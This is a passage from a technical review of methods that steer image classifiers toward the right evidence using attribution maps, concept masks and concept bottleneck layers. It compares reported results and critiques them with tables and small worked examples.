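| GALS | GALS, best version | 76.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| GALS | WeCLIP+ | 70.4% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| R4RR | GALS, from CLIP's ResNet | 83.8% | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| R4RR | GALS, from CLIP's transformer | 71.6% | 72.6% | 51.0% |
| R4RR | WeCLIP+ | 87.1% | 84.8% | 60.9% |

On the 100% version of Waterbirds, better maps did not improve results with the GALS loss, which stayed at the level of ordinary training. The R4RR loss and schedule reached 76.2% even with the coarse maps of the original GALS, so most of R4RR's improvement comes from its loss and schedule rather than its maps. On RedMeat, however, the R4RR loss did worse than the GALS loss when both used GALS maps, so it seems to depend on good maps when the photos are cluttered.

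The experiment changes the loss and the schedule together. With WeCLIP+ maps and both losses active from the start, R4RR scored 63.4%, about halfway between the GALS loss at 40.9% and the full method at 84.8%. This suggests that the loss and the schedule each contribute roughly half of the gain. But Yang does not report a run of the GALS loss with a classification phase first, and the gradient penalty might benefit from the same schedule.

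### How much error in the maps training tolerates

To test sensitivity to bad teacher maps, Yang corrupted 15% of the teacher maps before training, either blurring them heavily or inverting them so that the background became the target.

| Teacher maps | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | DecoyMNIST | RedMeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.1% | 84.8% | 95.8% | 60.9% |
| 15% blurred | 88.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 58.7% |
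| 15% inverted | 87.0% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 59.4% |

Accuracy on the worst group or class hardly changed, except for a small drop on RedMeat that is within the variation between runs. Yang concludes that R4RR is robust to moderate errors in the maps.

The 2×2 example shows why this test is easy. An inverted map has no mass at the top left and a third in each other cell. If 15% of the maps are inverted and nothing in the images shows which ones, the average target is 0.85 at the top left and 0.05 in each other cell. A perfect peak gives $Q$ values of 0.475 and 0.175. The average loss would fall further if the top left value could rise or the others could drop, but the scaling already holds them at their limits. The perfect peak is therefore still the best possible map, and would be until about 52% of the maps were inverted.

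Systematic errors follow the content of the image, so they do not average out in this way, and Yang acknowledges that the classifier may inherit them. Swapping the maps gives a better idea of how much these errors reduce accuracy than the corruption test does, because GALS maps contain CLIP's real errors. Replacing WeCLIP+ maps with GALS maps lowered R4RR's worst-group accuracy on the 100% version of Waterbirds by 9 to 12 points. Changing one component of the teacher also affected accuracy in some cases. For example, replacing CLIP with the vision-language model SigLIP2 lowered worst-class accuracy on RedMeat from 60.9% to 53.3%.

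Hundal and colleagues go further and call CLIP-derived regions untrustworthy as a training signal. Their method, CAMAL, uses the dataset's segmentation masks, which people have usually checked. It adds $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the loss, where $\alpha$ is the average value of the classifier's Grad-CAM map inside the mask and $\beta$ is the average outside it. CAMAL also reduces the computation this training needs by summing the class scores across a batch, which gives a separate Grad-CAM map for every image in one backward pass instead of the usual one pass per image.

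They compared CAMAL with a baseline trained on regions from CLIP, using six networks and three datasets (breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers). The average intersection over union between the classifier's map and the true mask was 34% to 81% with CAMAL and 2% to 13% with the baseline. Part of this gap arises because CAMAL's loss and this measure both reward a map that fills the whole mask. A classifier that recognises a flower by its centre alone would score poorly even though it relies on nothing spurious. Still, the baseline's scores are so low that its maps must have covered very little of the objects.

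## Fine-tuning with regions for several named concepts

GALS and R4RR give the classifier one region per image, such as the area that the prompt "bird" refers to. The classifier may use evidence from anywhere in that region, including the beak, the wings or a twig in front of the breast. A list of named parts could give more specific guidance if the training loss uses the names.

### RobustViT and whole-object masks

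The forerunner of this work still used one region per image. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, noticed that vision transformers trained on ImageNet often relied on the background, or on a few scattered pixels of the object. One model took a lemon for a golf ball because of the grass around it. Training such networks again from the start is expensive, so the researchers fine-tuned them briefly with a method called RobustViT. If $R$ is the evidence map and $S$ is a mask with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the two main losses are

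$$L_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R \odot (1-S),\, 0\big), \qquad L_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R \odot S,\, 1\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The background loss has a weight of 2 and the foreground loss only 0.3. Chefer and colleagues kept the second weight low because it asks for equal relevance everywhere on the object, which could stop a network from concentrating on a telling detail. A third loss treats the class that the network currently ranks first as the correct label. It is there to prevent the network from producing tidy maps and poor predictions.

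Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The main test was ImageNet-A, a collection of real photos that standard ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. Hand-drawn masks gave no advantage over masks from TokenCut, an automatic method that needs no labels. Over seven transformers, accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points with hand-drawn masks and 6.1 points with TokenCut masks. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively.

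### From class names to concept masks

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, keep this training procedure and change the masks. Their method, CFT, has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. Grounded-SAM searches 30 images of the class for each attribute and outlines what it finds.
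3. A filter drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of those images. It also requires the outlines to have an average intersection over union of at least 20% with a mask for the class.
4. Grounded-SAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training image, and CFT merges the outlines into one mask.
5. Fine-tuning raises the network's relevance inside the merged mask and lowers it outside.

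The filter resembles the one in ConEx, which Elisha and Barkan also worked on. The filter left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or about 3.7 per class. On average, a concept appeared in 29% of images. If this refers to images of the concept's own class, an average image contains about one of the concepts listed for its class (3.7 × 0.29 ≈ 1.1). Many of the merged masks must then cover a single part or nothing.

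*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* does not say where the class masks in step 3 come from, although it describes the method as free of manual annotation. ImageNet-S, the source of RobustViT's hand-drawn masks, has only ten training images with masks per class, so its training set alone could not have supplied masks for 30 images per class. Grounded-SAM could have made them from the class name. The source of the masks probably has little effect on the results, because the paper's supplement reports that every concept that passed the first threshold also passed the second. The filter therefore removed concepts for being rare but none for being badly placed. It could easily miss a badly placed concept, since it compares the class mask with the combined outlines of all the concepts.

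On ImageNet-A, a ViT-B (a mid-sized vision transformer) scored 27.92% with the filter and 26.01% without it. Raising both thresholds to 40% left 694 concepts and lowered the score to 24.59%. Lowering them to 5% and 10% left 2,435 concepts and gave 25.13%, which is worse than using no filter. This is odd if the filter helps by removing noise.

Some errors remain regardless of the thresholds. GPT-4o-mini occasionally produces a concept that no one could outline, such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion, and Grounded-SAM often misses parts that cover less than 2% of the image. The concept list also determines what counts as background. Elisha and colleagues mention water as useful evidence for a duck and a branch for a lorikeet. If "water" is on the list for ducks, CFT rewards relevance on the pond, which is what GALS and R4RR are designed to prevent on Waterbirds.

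### AttnLRP as a training signal

CFT computes the evidence map with AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers. The paper's rule has the same form as the LRP rule given earlier, but with attention weights in place of the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{kj} + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of token $j$ in one layer, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share that token $j$ passes back to token $i$ in the previous layer, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight between the two. A token's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives.

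AttnLRP includes more than this formula. *Playing the network backward* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that hold the attention weights fixed and pass relevance only through the values, the content that attention moves between tokens. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights, so its map can assign relevance to the tokens that made the network attend to a particular place.

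Elisha and colleagues chose AttnLRP, an LRP method, because the relevance adds up to the class score, which ties the map to the prediction. But the losses need values between 0 and 1, and raw LRP relevance can be negative or much larger, so the map has to be rescaled and its total no longer equals the score. The test results are a better argument for AttnLRP. On ImageNet-A, CFT scored 27.82% with AttnLRP and 25.88% with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures, it scored 48.54% with AttnLRP and 43.32% with Grad-CAM.

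### The losses

Let $\Phi_p$ be the rescaled relevance at position $p$, and let $S$ now be the set of positions inside the merged mask and $\bar{S}$ the set of positions outside it. The two alignment losses are

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \log \Phi_p, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar{S}|}\sum_{p \in \bar{S}} \log (1 - \Phi_p)$$

and the full loss is

$$L = 0.8\,\big(0.5\,L_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{out}}\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

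The last term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, is the cross-entropy with the network's own top class as the label, as in RobustViT. It is meant to keep the predictions steady. As written, however, the label changes whenever fine-tuning changes the top class, so the term mainly makes the network more confident.

A 2×2 example shows how much of the naming remains after the concepts' regions are merged into one mask. The top left cell contains a beak, the top right cell a wing, and the two bottom cells water. The beak and the wing are both on the concept list, so the mask covers the top row.

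| Beak | Wing | Water, left | Water, right | $0.5\,L_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.49 |

The loss is the same whether a network relies mostly on the beak or mostly on the wing, and swapping the two names would not change it. The names help to draw the mask, but after step 4 no information remains about which concept is where.

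### How large the gains are

Like Chefer and colleagues, Elisha and colleagues trained on three images from each of 500 classes. They tested three transformers and a convolutional network. ViT-B's scores differ considerably between parts of the paper. The table compares the main results, which also appear on the project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, with those from the experiment on types of mask. ObjectNet contains photos of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

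| Test set | Headline results, before → after | Mask experiment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.26% → 27.76% | 16.09% → 26.05% |
| ObjectNet | 33.26% → 54.28% | 35.12% → 42.29% |
| ImageNet-R | 30.26% → 48.47% | 33.81% → 36.69% |

On ImageNet-R, the gain is either 3 or 18 points. For ImageNet-A, the paper contains five different scores for ViT-B after fine-tuning with the standard settings: 24.11%, 26.05%, 27.76%, 27.82% and 27.92%. The paper does not explain these differences, and chance variation between runs can't account for them, since the standard deviation over five random selections of classes was 0.14 points. It seems safest to compare numbers only within one experiment and to treat the headline gains as an upper estimate.

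Another experiment compares the 500 classes used in fine-tuning with the 500 left out. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.31 points for the trained classes and 7.98 points for the held-out ones. ViT-B reached 22.95% on the trained classes and 25.43% on the held-out ones. Its overall accuracy must lie between these figures, so the headline score of 27.76% can't come from the same runs.

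The held-out result also bears on whether naming the concepts helps. CFT used no concept masks for the held-out classes, yet they improved at least as much as the classes with masks. Some parts are common to many classes, so training on one bird's beak may help with another's. But Chefer and colleagues also found similar gains on trained and held-out classes, using masks that did not mark separate parts. A general tendency to ignore backgrounds would explain both results.

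### Whether the names matter

The most direct test keeps CFT's loss but replaces the concept masks with masks of the whole object. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B scored 26.05% with concept masks and 24.12% with object masks. DINOv2, another transformer, scored 27.88% and 25.91%. Elisha and colleagues also made object masks by giving Grounded-SAM the class name, and report almost the same results as with the original object masks. This suggests that the segmentation tool did not cause the difference between concept masks and object masks.

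The concept masks thus lead by about two points, which is less than the spread among the paper's own scores for ViT-B. In the experiment on the loss terms, the full method scored 24.11%, no better than the object masks. The lead over RobustViT is also small on SI-Score, a set of synthetic images that vary an object's position, rotation and size. When RobustViT used hand-drawn masks, the lead was between 0.1 and 0.7 points for ViT-B.

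Removing one part of the loss at a time shows which parts the gain depends on. The table compares CFT's results for ViT-B on ImageNet-A with those that Chefer and colleagues published for RobustViT in 2022.

| Version of the loss | CFT, concept masks | RobustViT, object masks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.09% | 16.0% |
| Full loss | 24.11% | 24.1% |
| No reward inside the mask | 24.10% | 24.1% |
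| No penalty outside the mask | 19.14% | 19.1% |
| No classification term | 17.96% | 17.9% |
| True labels in the classification term | 21.35% | 21.5% |

On ImageNet-A, CFT does just as well without the reward for relevance on named concepts. Removing the penalty for relevance outside them lowers accuracy by about five points, and removing the classification term lowers it by about six. The names therefore seem to matter on this dataset only because they mark the area exempt from the penalty. On ImageNet-R, however, removing the reward lowered accuracy from 36.34% to 34.37%, perhaps because the penalty has little effect on drawings, which often have plain backgrounds.

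The two columns agree to within 0.15 points. This is surprising because the methods used different masks, attribution methods and loss formulas. The paper does not comment on the match. Until someone repeats the experiment, the table is better evidence about this type of fine-tuning in general than about concept masks.

Even a reliable two-point lead would not show that naming the concepts caused it, because a concept mask differs from an object mask in size and shape as well as in meaning. According to Elisha and colleagues, the retained concepts covered only about 35% of the relevant region, and a smaller mask means a larger area is penalized. The paper doesn't include a fair control, which would use random patches of the object with the same total area as the named parts.

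### TIDE: a separate map for each concept

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) keeps the concepts separate throughout training. Its problem is also harder than CFT's, because the network trains on one kind of picture, such as photos, and must then classify other kinds, such as sketches.

TIDE makes its concept maps without hand labelling. GPT-3.5 lists stable features for each class, such as whiskers, ears and eyes for a cat. A diffusion model then generates one example image from a text prompt containing those words, and its internal attention shows which part of the image belongs to each word. A matching method called DIFT transfers the regions from this one image to all the real cat images in the dataset by finding pixels with similar features in the diffusion model.

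The next step selects the concepts to train on. Agarwal and colleagues train an ordinary ResNet-18, compute its Grad-CAM map $S^c$ for each class, and measure how much of each concept's region $G^k$ the map covers:

$$O_c^k(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min\big(S^c_{ij},\, G^k_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}}$$

They keep concepts whose average overlap exceeds a threshold. This excludes irrelevant names, but also any useful part that the ordinary classifier ignores.

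TIDE then trains a network to predict both the class and the concepts. The saliency loss compares a separate Grad-CAM map $S^k$ for each concept with its own target:

$$L_{\text{sal}} = \frac{1}{|K_c|} \sum_{k \in K_c} \big\| S^k - G^k \big\|^2$$

where $K_c$ is the set of concepts for the class. In the 2×2 example, this loss is 0 if the "beak" map has a 1 on the beak and the "wing" map has a 1 on the wing, with zeros elsewhere. If the two maps are swapped, the loss is 2. CFT's merged mask can't detect that mistake.

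Another loss uses the regions to compare features. For each concept, TIDE adds up the activations of the last convolutional layer inside the concept's region, which gives a vector $f^k$. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = \max\big(0,\; d(f^k_x, f^k_{x^+}) - d(f^k_x, f^{k'}_{x^-}) + 1\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is an altered copy of image $x$, and $x^-$ is an image that shows a different concept $k'$. For example, training pulls together the vectors for eyes in different styles and pushes them away from the vectors for ears.

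The table shows what each part adds on PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. The figures are averages over all choices of training style.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.35% |
| With concept labels | 49.71% |
| With the saliency loss | 49.93% |
| With the feature comparison | 73.67% |
| With correction at test time | 80.02% |

The saliency loss, the part most like CFT, adds 0.22 points. One likely reason is that it changes the maps for the concept outputs, while the class output can keep using whatever it used before. The feature comparison, which acts on the layer that both outputs share, adds almost 24 points. Part of this gain may come from the altered copies rather than from the concepts. Agarwal and colleagues made these copies by blurring the images, reducing the number of colours and extracting edges, and an edge drawing of a photo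 looks a lot like a sketch. The experiment has no version that uses the altered copies without the concept regions.

The result in the last row depends directly on naming the concepts separately. TIDE stores an average feature vector, or signature, for each concept. When the network predicts "guitar", TIDE checks whether the features in the maps for "strings" and "knobs" are close to their signatures. If either is too far away, TIDE hides the area that supported the prediction and classifies the image again, up to ten times. For a network trained on photos and tested on sketches, this raised accuracy from 74.79% to 82.29%. TIDE flagged 27.8% of the images. Judging by the reported figures, about a quarter of these were classified correctly before the correction, and 52.5% were afterward. Of the images it did not flag, 93.8% were classified correctly.

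TIDE also did much better than the next best method on the other three datasets. On VLCS, for example, where the styles differ mainly in background and viewpoint, it scored 77.08% against 63.71%. So separate concept regions may well be useful in training, but the evidence favours using them to organise features and check predictions rather than to correct the attribution map.

### From class descriptions to critiques of single images

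CFT and TIDE use a language model to generate the concepts for each class. LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, by Koebler and colleagues, instead has an expert describe each class once. For malignant skin lesions, the description mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several distinct colours. GPT-4o then judges the regions the classifier relies on against the description.

To find those regions, the method takes the positive attribution $\Phi_i^+$ at each pixel $i$ and divides it by the total, which gives a probability distribution over the image. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to this distribution, so that each component covers one concentration of evidence. A first call to GPT-4o, the Critic, writes an assessment of every cluster. A second call, the Judge, turns the assessment into a verdict $R_j$, which is 1 if cluster $C_j$ is spurious and 0 otherwise. The mask for the gradient penalty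 from *Right for the Right Reasons* is then

$$A = \sum_j R_j\, \mathbf{1}[C_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C_j]$ is 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside it. The classifier then trains on batches of 64 ordinary images and 8 with such masks. As in CFT, the concept names disappear before training. "Irregular border" influences the Critic's judgement, but the loss only receives a map of forbidden pixels.

On Decoy MNIST, the corrected network came close to one trained with perfect masks of the grey squares. The two medical tests are more demanding. In the knee X-rays, a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy training images but 2.5% of those with arthritis. In the skin photos, half of the benign lesions had coloured bandages nearby, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. The table gives average accuracy over the groups, then accuracy on the worst group. Subsampling means training on groups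 of equal size, which requires knowing which images contain the tag or bandage.

| Method | Knee, average | Knee, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| Subsampling | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |

Unlike subsampling, the method raised accuracy on the worst group in both datasets without lowering average accuracy. But the corrected knee classifier still correctly diagnoses only 19.1% of arthritic knees with a tag. Random guessing would get about 50% right in every group, since both tasks have two classes.

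Better critiques led to larger gains in worst-group accuracy. On the knee images, GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the clusters that contained part of a tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. GPT-5 rejected all of them, for a gain of 20 points, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 42%, for a gain of 9. These percentages do not account for useful clusters that a model rejected by mistake. With outlines from the Segment Anything Model, the rejection rate was also 87%, but the gain was only 11 points because the outlines often put the tag and the knee in one segment.

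These experiments don't test whether the method can find a shortcut that nobody suspected. The Critic's instructions identify the letters R and L as spurious in the knee images and bandages as spurious in the skin images. However, GPT-4o also rejected clusters on shadows and reflections in the skin photos because the clusters lay outside the lesion, even though the instructions don't mention shadows or reflections.

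A shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a warmer tint in every photo of a malignant lesion, leaves no separate cluster to reject, much like the colours in ColoredMNIST. Koebler and colleagues tested a related case by altering whole skin images in the test set. Their method reduced the resulting loss of accuracy by 2.5 points for altered brightness, 2.2 for blur and 5.5 for altered contrast. These changes appeared only after training and had no link to the diagnosis, so the test shows that the classifier became somewhat less sensitive to image quality, but not that the method can remove a tint the classifier has learned to use.

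## Training internal units to carry named concepts

GALS, R4RR and CFT control where in the image a classifier's evidence lies, but not what its internal units represent. A classifier trained with R4RR could take all its evidence from the bird and still have no unit for "yellow bill", because that information might be spread across fifty channels. Other methods include the concept in the training loss. Some choose a direction in a layer's activation space and control how strongly the prediction depends on it. Others reserve one unit for each concept and train it to be active when the concept is present. Both kinds start from a named concept, whereas CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens look for names after training.

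### Penalising a concept vector

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, turned TCAV from a test into a training loss. The loss measures the angle between a concept vector $v_C$ and the gradient of the classification loss $L_o$:

$$L_C(x) = \left| \cos\big( \nabla L_o(f_l(x)),\, v_C \big) \right|$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation of layer $l$ for image $x$, and the gradient is with respect to that activation. Fine-tuning on $L_o + \lambda L_C$ makes the classifier less sensitive to the concept, while replacing $L_C$ with $1 - L_C$ makes it more sensitive. The absolute value keeps training from pushing the gradient past a right angle, which would create the opposite bias.

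With a concept vector of (1, 0) and a gradient of (3, 4), the loss is 3/5 = 0.6. It falls to 0 if the gradient is (0, 5). A gradient of (0.03, 0.04) also gives 0.6, so the loss penalises the concept's share of the total sensitivity rather than the gradient's size.

Gupta and colleagues made two additions. The first lets the loss act on a middle layer. They group each class's activations into clusters and replace $L_o$ with the average squared distance from $f_l(x)$ to the cluster centres. The gradient of this distance is $2(f_l(x) - \bar{P})$, where $\bar{P}$ is the mean of the centres. The penalty is therefore high when an image differs from its class average mainly along the concept vector. This version does not use the class score, so it does not directly limit how later layers use the concept.

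The second addition is a teacher model, DINO. If every zero in the training data is red, the classifier may not separate "red" from "zero", which makes it a poor source for a "red" vector. The researchers therefore took the vector from DINO, after a small network had mapped DINO's activations into the classifier's space. In this mapped space, the "red" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.287 with red patches, compared with −0.023 for a vector learned in the biased classifier.

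One test used digits whose colours in the test set are the reverse of those in training. A concept vector has no location, so it can separate colour from shape where a mask can't. Accuracy was 0.1% before fine-tuning, 27.0% with the cluster centres alone, 30.9% with the teacher alone and 41.8% with both. Adding the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which does not help by itself here, raised the combined result to 50.9%. The edge-shaped teacher maps of Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% on this type of data.

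The teacher must have learned the concept. With small teachers trained on colour-biased digits, accuracy fell from 40.5% when 5% of the teacher's training images were biased to 23.6% when all of them were. Accuracy was also 23.6% with a teacher trained only on grey digits.

Gupta and colleagues also cite lower TCAV scores as a sign that the bias shrank. For example, the score for "age" in a gender classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.13. But a score of 0.5 is neutral, so the classifier's sensitivity to age may have changed sign rather than disappeared. The remaining sensitivity could also be negligible, because TCAV ignores the size of the effect.

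### Later work on concept directions

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) presents a similar method, RR-ClArC, which penalises the gradient along a concept vector. It also worked for artefacts with no fixed location, which the pixel-based penalty did not handle. Of the methods compared, it had the best balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on biased ones. Accuracy on clean images can still drop, because the vector for an artefact may overlap with the vectors for useful concepts, so that training suppresses both.

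*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid this drawback by constraining the weight updates. The pretrained model keeps whatever it already stores along the unwanted direction, but fine-tuning is not allowed to add new reliance on it. If $h(\theta)$ measures the component of the weights $\theta$ along that direction and $J_h$ is its derivative, each update $\delta\theta$ must satisfy $J_h\,\delta\theta = 0$. Training uses the permitted update closest to the ordinary one.

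Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, place such methods in a wider framework. They distinguish *expression*, meaning which concepts a model's activations or outputs contain, from *reliance*, meaning which concepts its decisions depend on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision doesn't depend on it. For reliance, they add to the training loss a multiple of

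$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

where $\nu(z,v)$ is the attribution of the output to direction $v$ at activation $z$. With a linear output and the gradient as the attribution, this is the penalty $w_2^2$ from the waterbird example in the section on text-prompted regions. Unlike the cosine in Concept Distillation, it depends on the size of the effect.

On the 100% version of Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy at its ceiling in three training set-ups. R4RR reached 84.8% with ResNet-50, a weaker network than the DINOv2 they started from, so comparing the results doesn't show which loss is better. Fel and colleagues also reduced sycophancy in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Training against a direction can change how the network encodes the concept, so a detector fitted before training may stop working. Newly fitted linear detectors still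 recovered the concept in most settings.

### Concept bottleneck models

A penalty on a direction leaves the rest of the network without names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead gave every unit in one layer a name. Their classifier has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image into one score per concept and $f$ predicts the class from those scores alone. There are three ways to train it:

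- **Independent.** Train $g$ to predict the concept labels and, separately, train $f$ on the true labels.
- **Sequential.** Train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces.
- **Joint.** Train both together on the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

The design allows *interventions*. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur on a knee X-ray is an artefact, they can set the bone-spur score to zero and get a new prediction. Correcting some of the concept scores raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary network. But an intervention makes sense only if the unit responds to the concept it is named after.

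On CUB, the joint version misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.3% for the sequential version and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Its average error on individual concepts was 3.1%. Koh and colleagues measured that error against species-level labels they had created by majority vote, so the low error does not show that the units respond to what is visible in the image.

### Training units to match CLIP

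Concept bottleneck models need a label for every concept in every training image. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this requirement with four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists features for each class. Filters drop phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name or another phrase, or a poor match for all the training images.
2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase. The same images also go through the classifier's existing layers, known as the backbone.
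3. A new linear layer, with one unit for each phrase, learns to reproduce CLIP's scores from the backbone's features.
4. A final layer learns to predict the class from these units, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

Step 3 is CLIP-Dissect in reverse, because the phrase stays fixed and the unit changes. Let $q_i$ be the list of activations of unit $i$ across all training images and $P_i$ the list of CLIP scores for phrase $i$. After rescaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $\bar{q}_i$ and $\bar{P}_i$, the loss is

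$$L = -\sum_i \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_i^{\,3}}{\big\|\bar{q}_i^{\,3}\big\|\,\big\|\bar{P}_i^{\,3}\big\|}$$

The cube applies to each entry separately, and the fraction is the cosine between the two cubed lists. Cubing gives most of the weight to the images that match the phrase best. If five images have rescaled CLIP scores of 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the first accounts for 80% of the list's squared length before cubing and 99.9% after.

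Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the cubed similarity in CLIP-Dissect's final-layer test on a ResNet-50. It gave the exact name for 63% of the units on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary cosine. CLIP-Dissect's usual score reached 77%, but it can't serve as a loss because it isn't differentiable. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the cubed loss to train concept units alongside a sparse autoencoder.

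After training, the method deletes every unit whose similarity to its phrase is below 0.45 on held-out images. This left 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.3% on CUB and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% and 74.4% for the same backbones with an equally sparse final layer and no named units.

### A name without a location

The label-free loss receives one number per image and phrase, so it contains no information about location. Many backbones also average their features over all positions before the concept layer. Suppose a photo is divided into a 2×2 grid, with a bird's bill in the top left cell and water in the other three, and a unit's activation is the average of its four local values. The activation is 1 whether the local value is 4 on the bill and 0 elsewhere, 4 on one water cell and 0 elsewhere, or 1 in every cell, so the loss is the same in all three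 cases.

More images help only if bill color varies in them independently of the features around the bill. If birds with yellow bills usually also have a particular head pattern, a unit that responds to the head pattern will match CLIP's scores for "yellow bill" almost as well as one that responds to the bill. A unit that fits this loss perfectly will also reproduce CLIP's errors.

Human concept labels have the same gap because they also describe the whole image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied attribution methods to concept units and found that the units did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Changing the architecture does not necessarily solve this. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept its own learned attention over the image, but its concept loss still treats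 every concept associated with an image's class as present in that image.

### A target for each part of the image

One remedy is to query CLIP about each part of the image separately. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) does this with the red-circle procedure that language-anchored decomposition also uses. A 7×7 grid requires 49 marked copies of each image, or about 63 million pictures for ImageNet's training set, though CLIP has to encode them only once.

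Their model, SALF-CBM, skips the averaging before the concept layer. It applies the same linear layer at every grid position, which produces a 7×7 *concept map* for each phrase. The loss is the cubed cosine again, now computed for each phrase $m$ and position $(h, w)$:

$$L = -\sum_m \sum_{h,w} \text{sim}\big(q_{m,h,w},\, P_{m,h,w}\big)$$

where each list again runs over all the training images. The model then averages each map into one score and predicts the class from the scores. A user can also edit a map in one place. In a photo of a traffic light that the model had labelled "parking meter", raising "a flashing light" and one other concept in the region of the lights corrected the prediction.

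The loss only compares different images at the same position. Rescaling each list removes any constant difference between two positions, so nothing in the loss directly rewards a higher value on the bill than on the water in the same photo. Using the same layer at every position probably makes up for much of this. A second weakness is that CLIP still receives the whole picture along with the circle, so the context can affect all 49 scores.

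SALF-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.3%, 3.4 points above the label-free model's, and the two were level on CUB. To test the maps, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version whose phrases were class names, such as "an image of a goose", and compared its maps with object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. The average intersection over union was 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best other method and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. This shows that the maps can find a whole object such as a goose, but the test did not check whether the map for a phrase like "long neck" lies on the neck.

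### Agreement between two concept layers

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, published in April 2026, use a weaker spatial signal that needs no extra CLIP scores. Their model, HIL-CBM, has two concept layers on one backbone. One contains general concepts and predicts broad categories such as "dog", and the other contains specific concepts and predicts classes such as "Tibetan mastiff". Both train with the cubed cosine loss. An additional loss penalises disagreement about location:

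$$L_{\text{vis}} = \left\| G^{\text{general}} - G^{\text{specific}} \right\|^2$$

where each $G$ is a Grad-CAM map for the sum of all the concept scores in one layer. The idea is that evidence for "dog" and evidence for "Tibetan mastiff" should come from the same part of the photo.

The two layers can agree on the wrong location. If both rely on the grass, the loss is zero. And because each map covers the sum of a layer's concepts, swapping the locations of "ears" and "tail" within a layer would leave the map unchanged.

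Without the other additions, this loss raised accuracy on the specific classes from 73.9% to 74.8% on CUB but lowered it from 45.4% to 44.1% on Places365, a set of scenes. In a study using 35 images, 50 people rated how much the explanations helped them understand the correct class. HIL-CBM scored 3.39 out of 5, and the original label-free model scored 2.85. The explanations were text only, and Xie and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlined parts, so there is no evidence yet that the loss locates any concept correctly in an image.

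### Supervising the regions directly

Unlike label-free models, the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM) is trained with human concept labels. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (November 2026), Yan, Feng and colleagues also train it with masks, boxes or part locations that show where each concept is. Together, these provide much stronger supervision than CLIP scores. After training, the model takes only the image as input.

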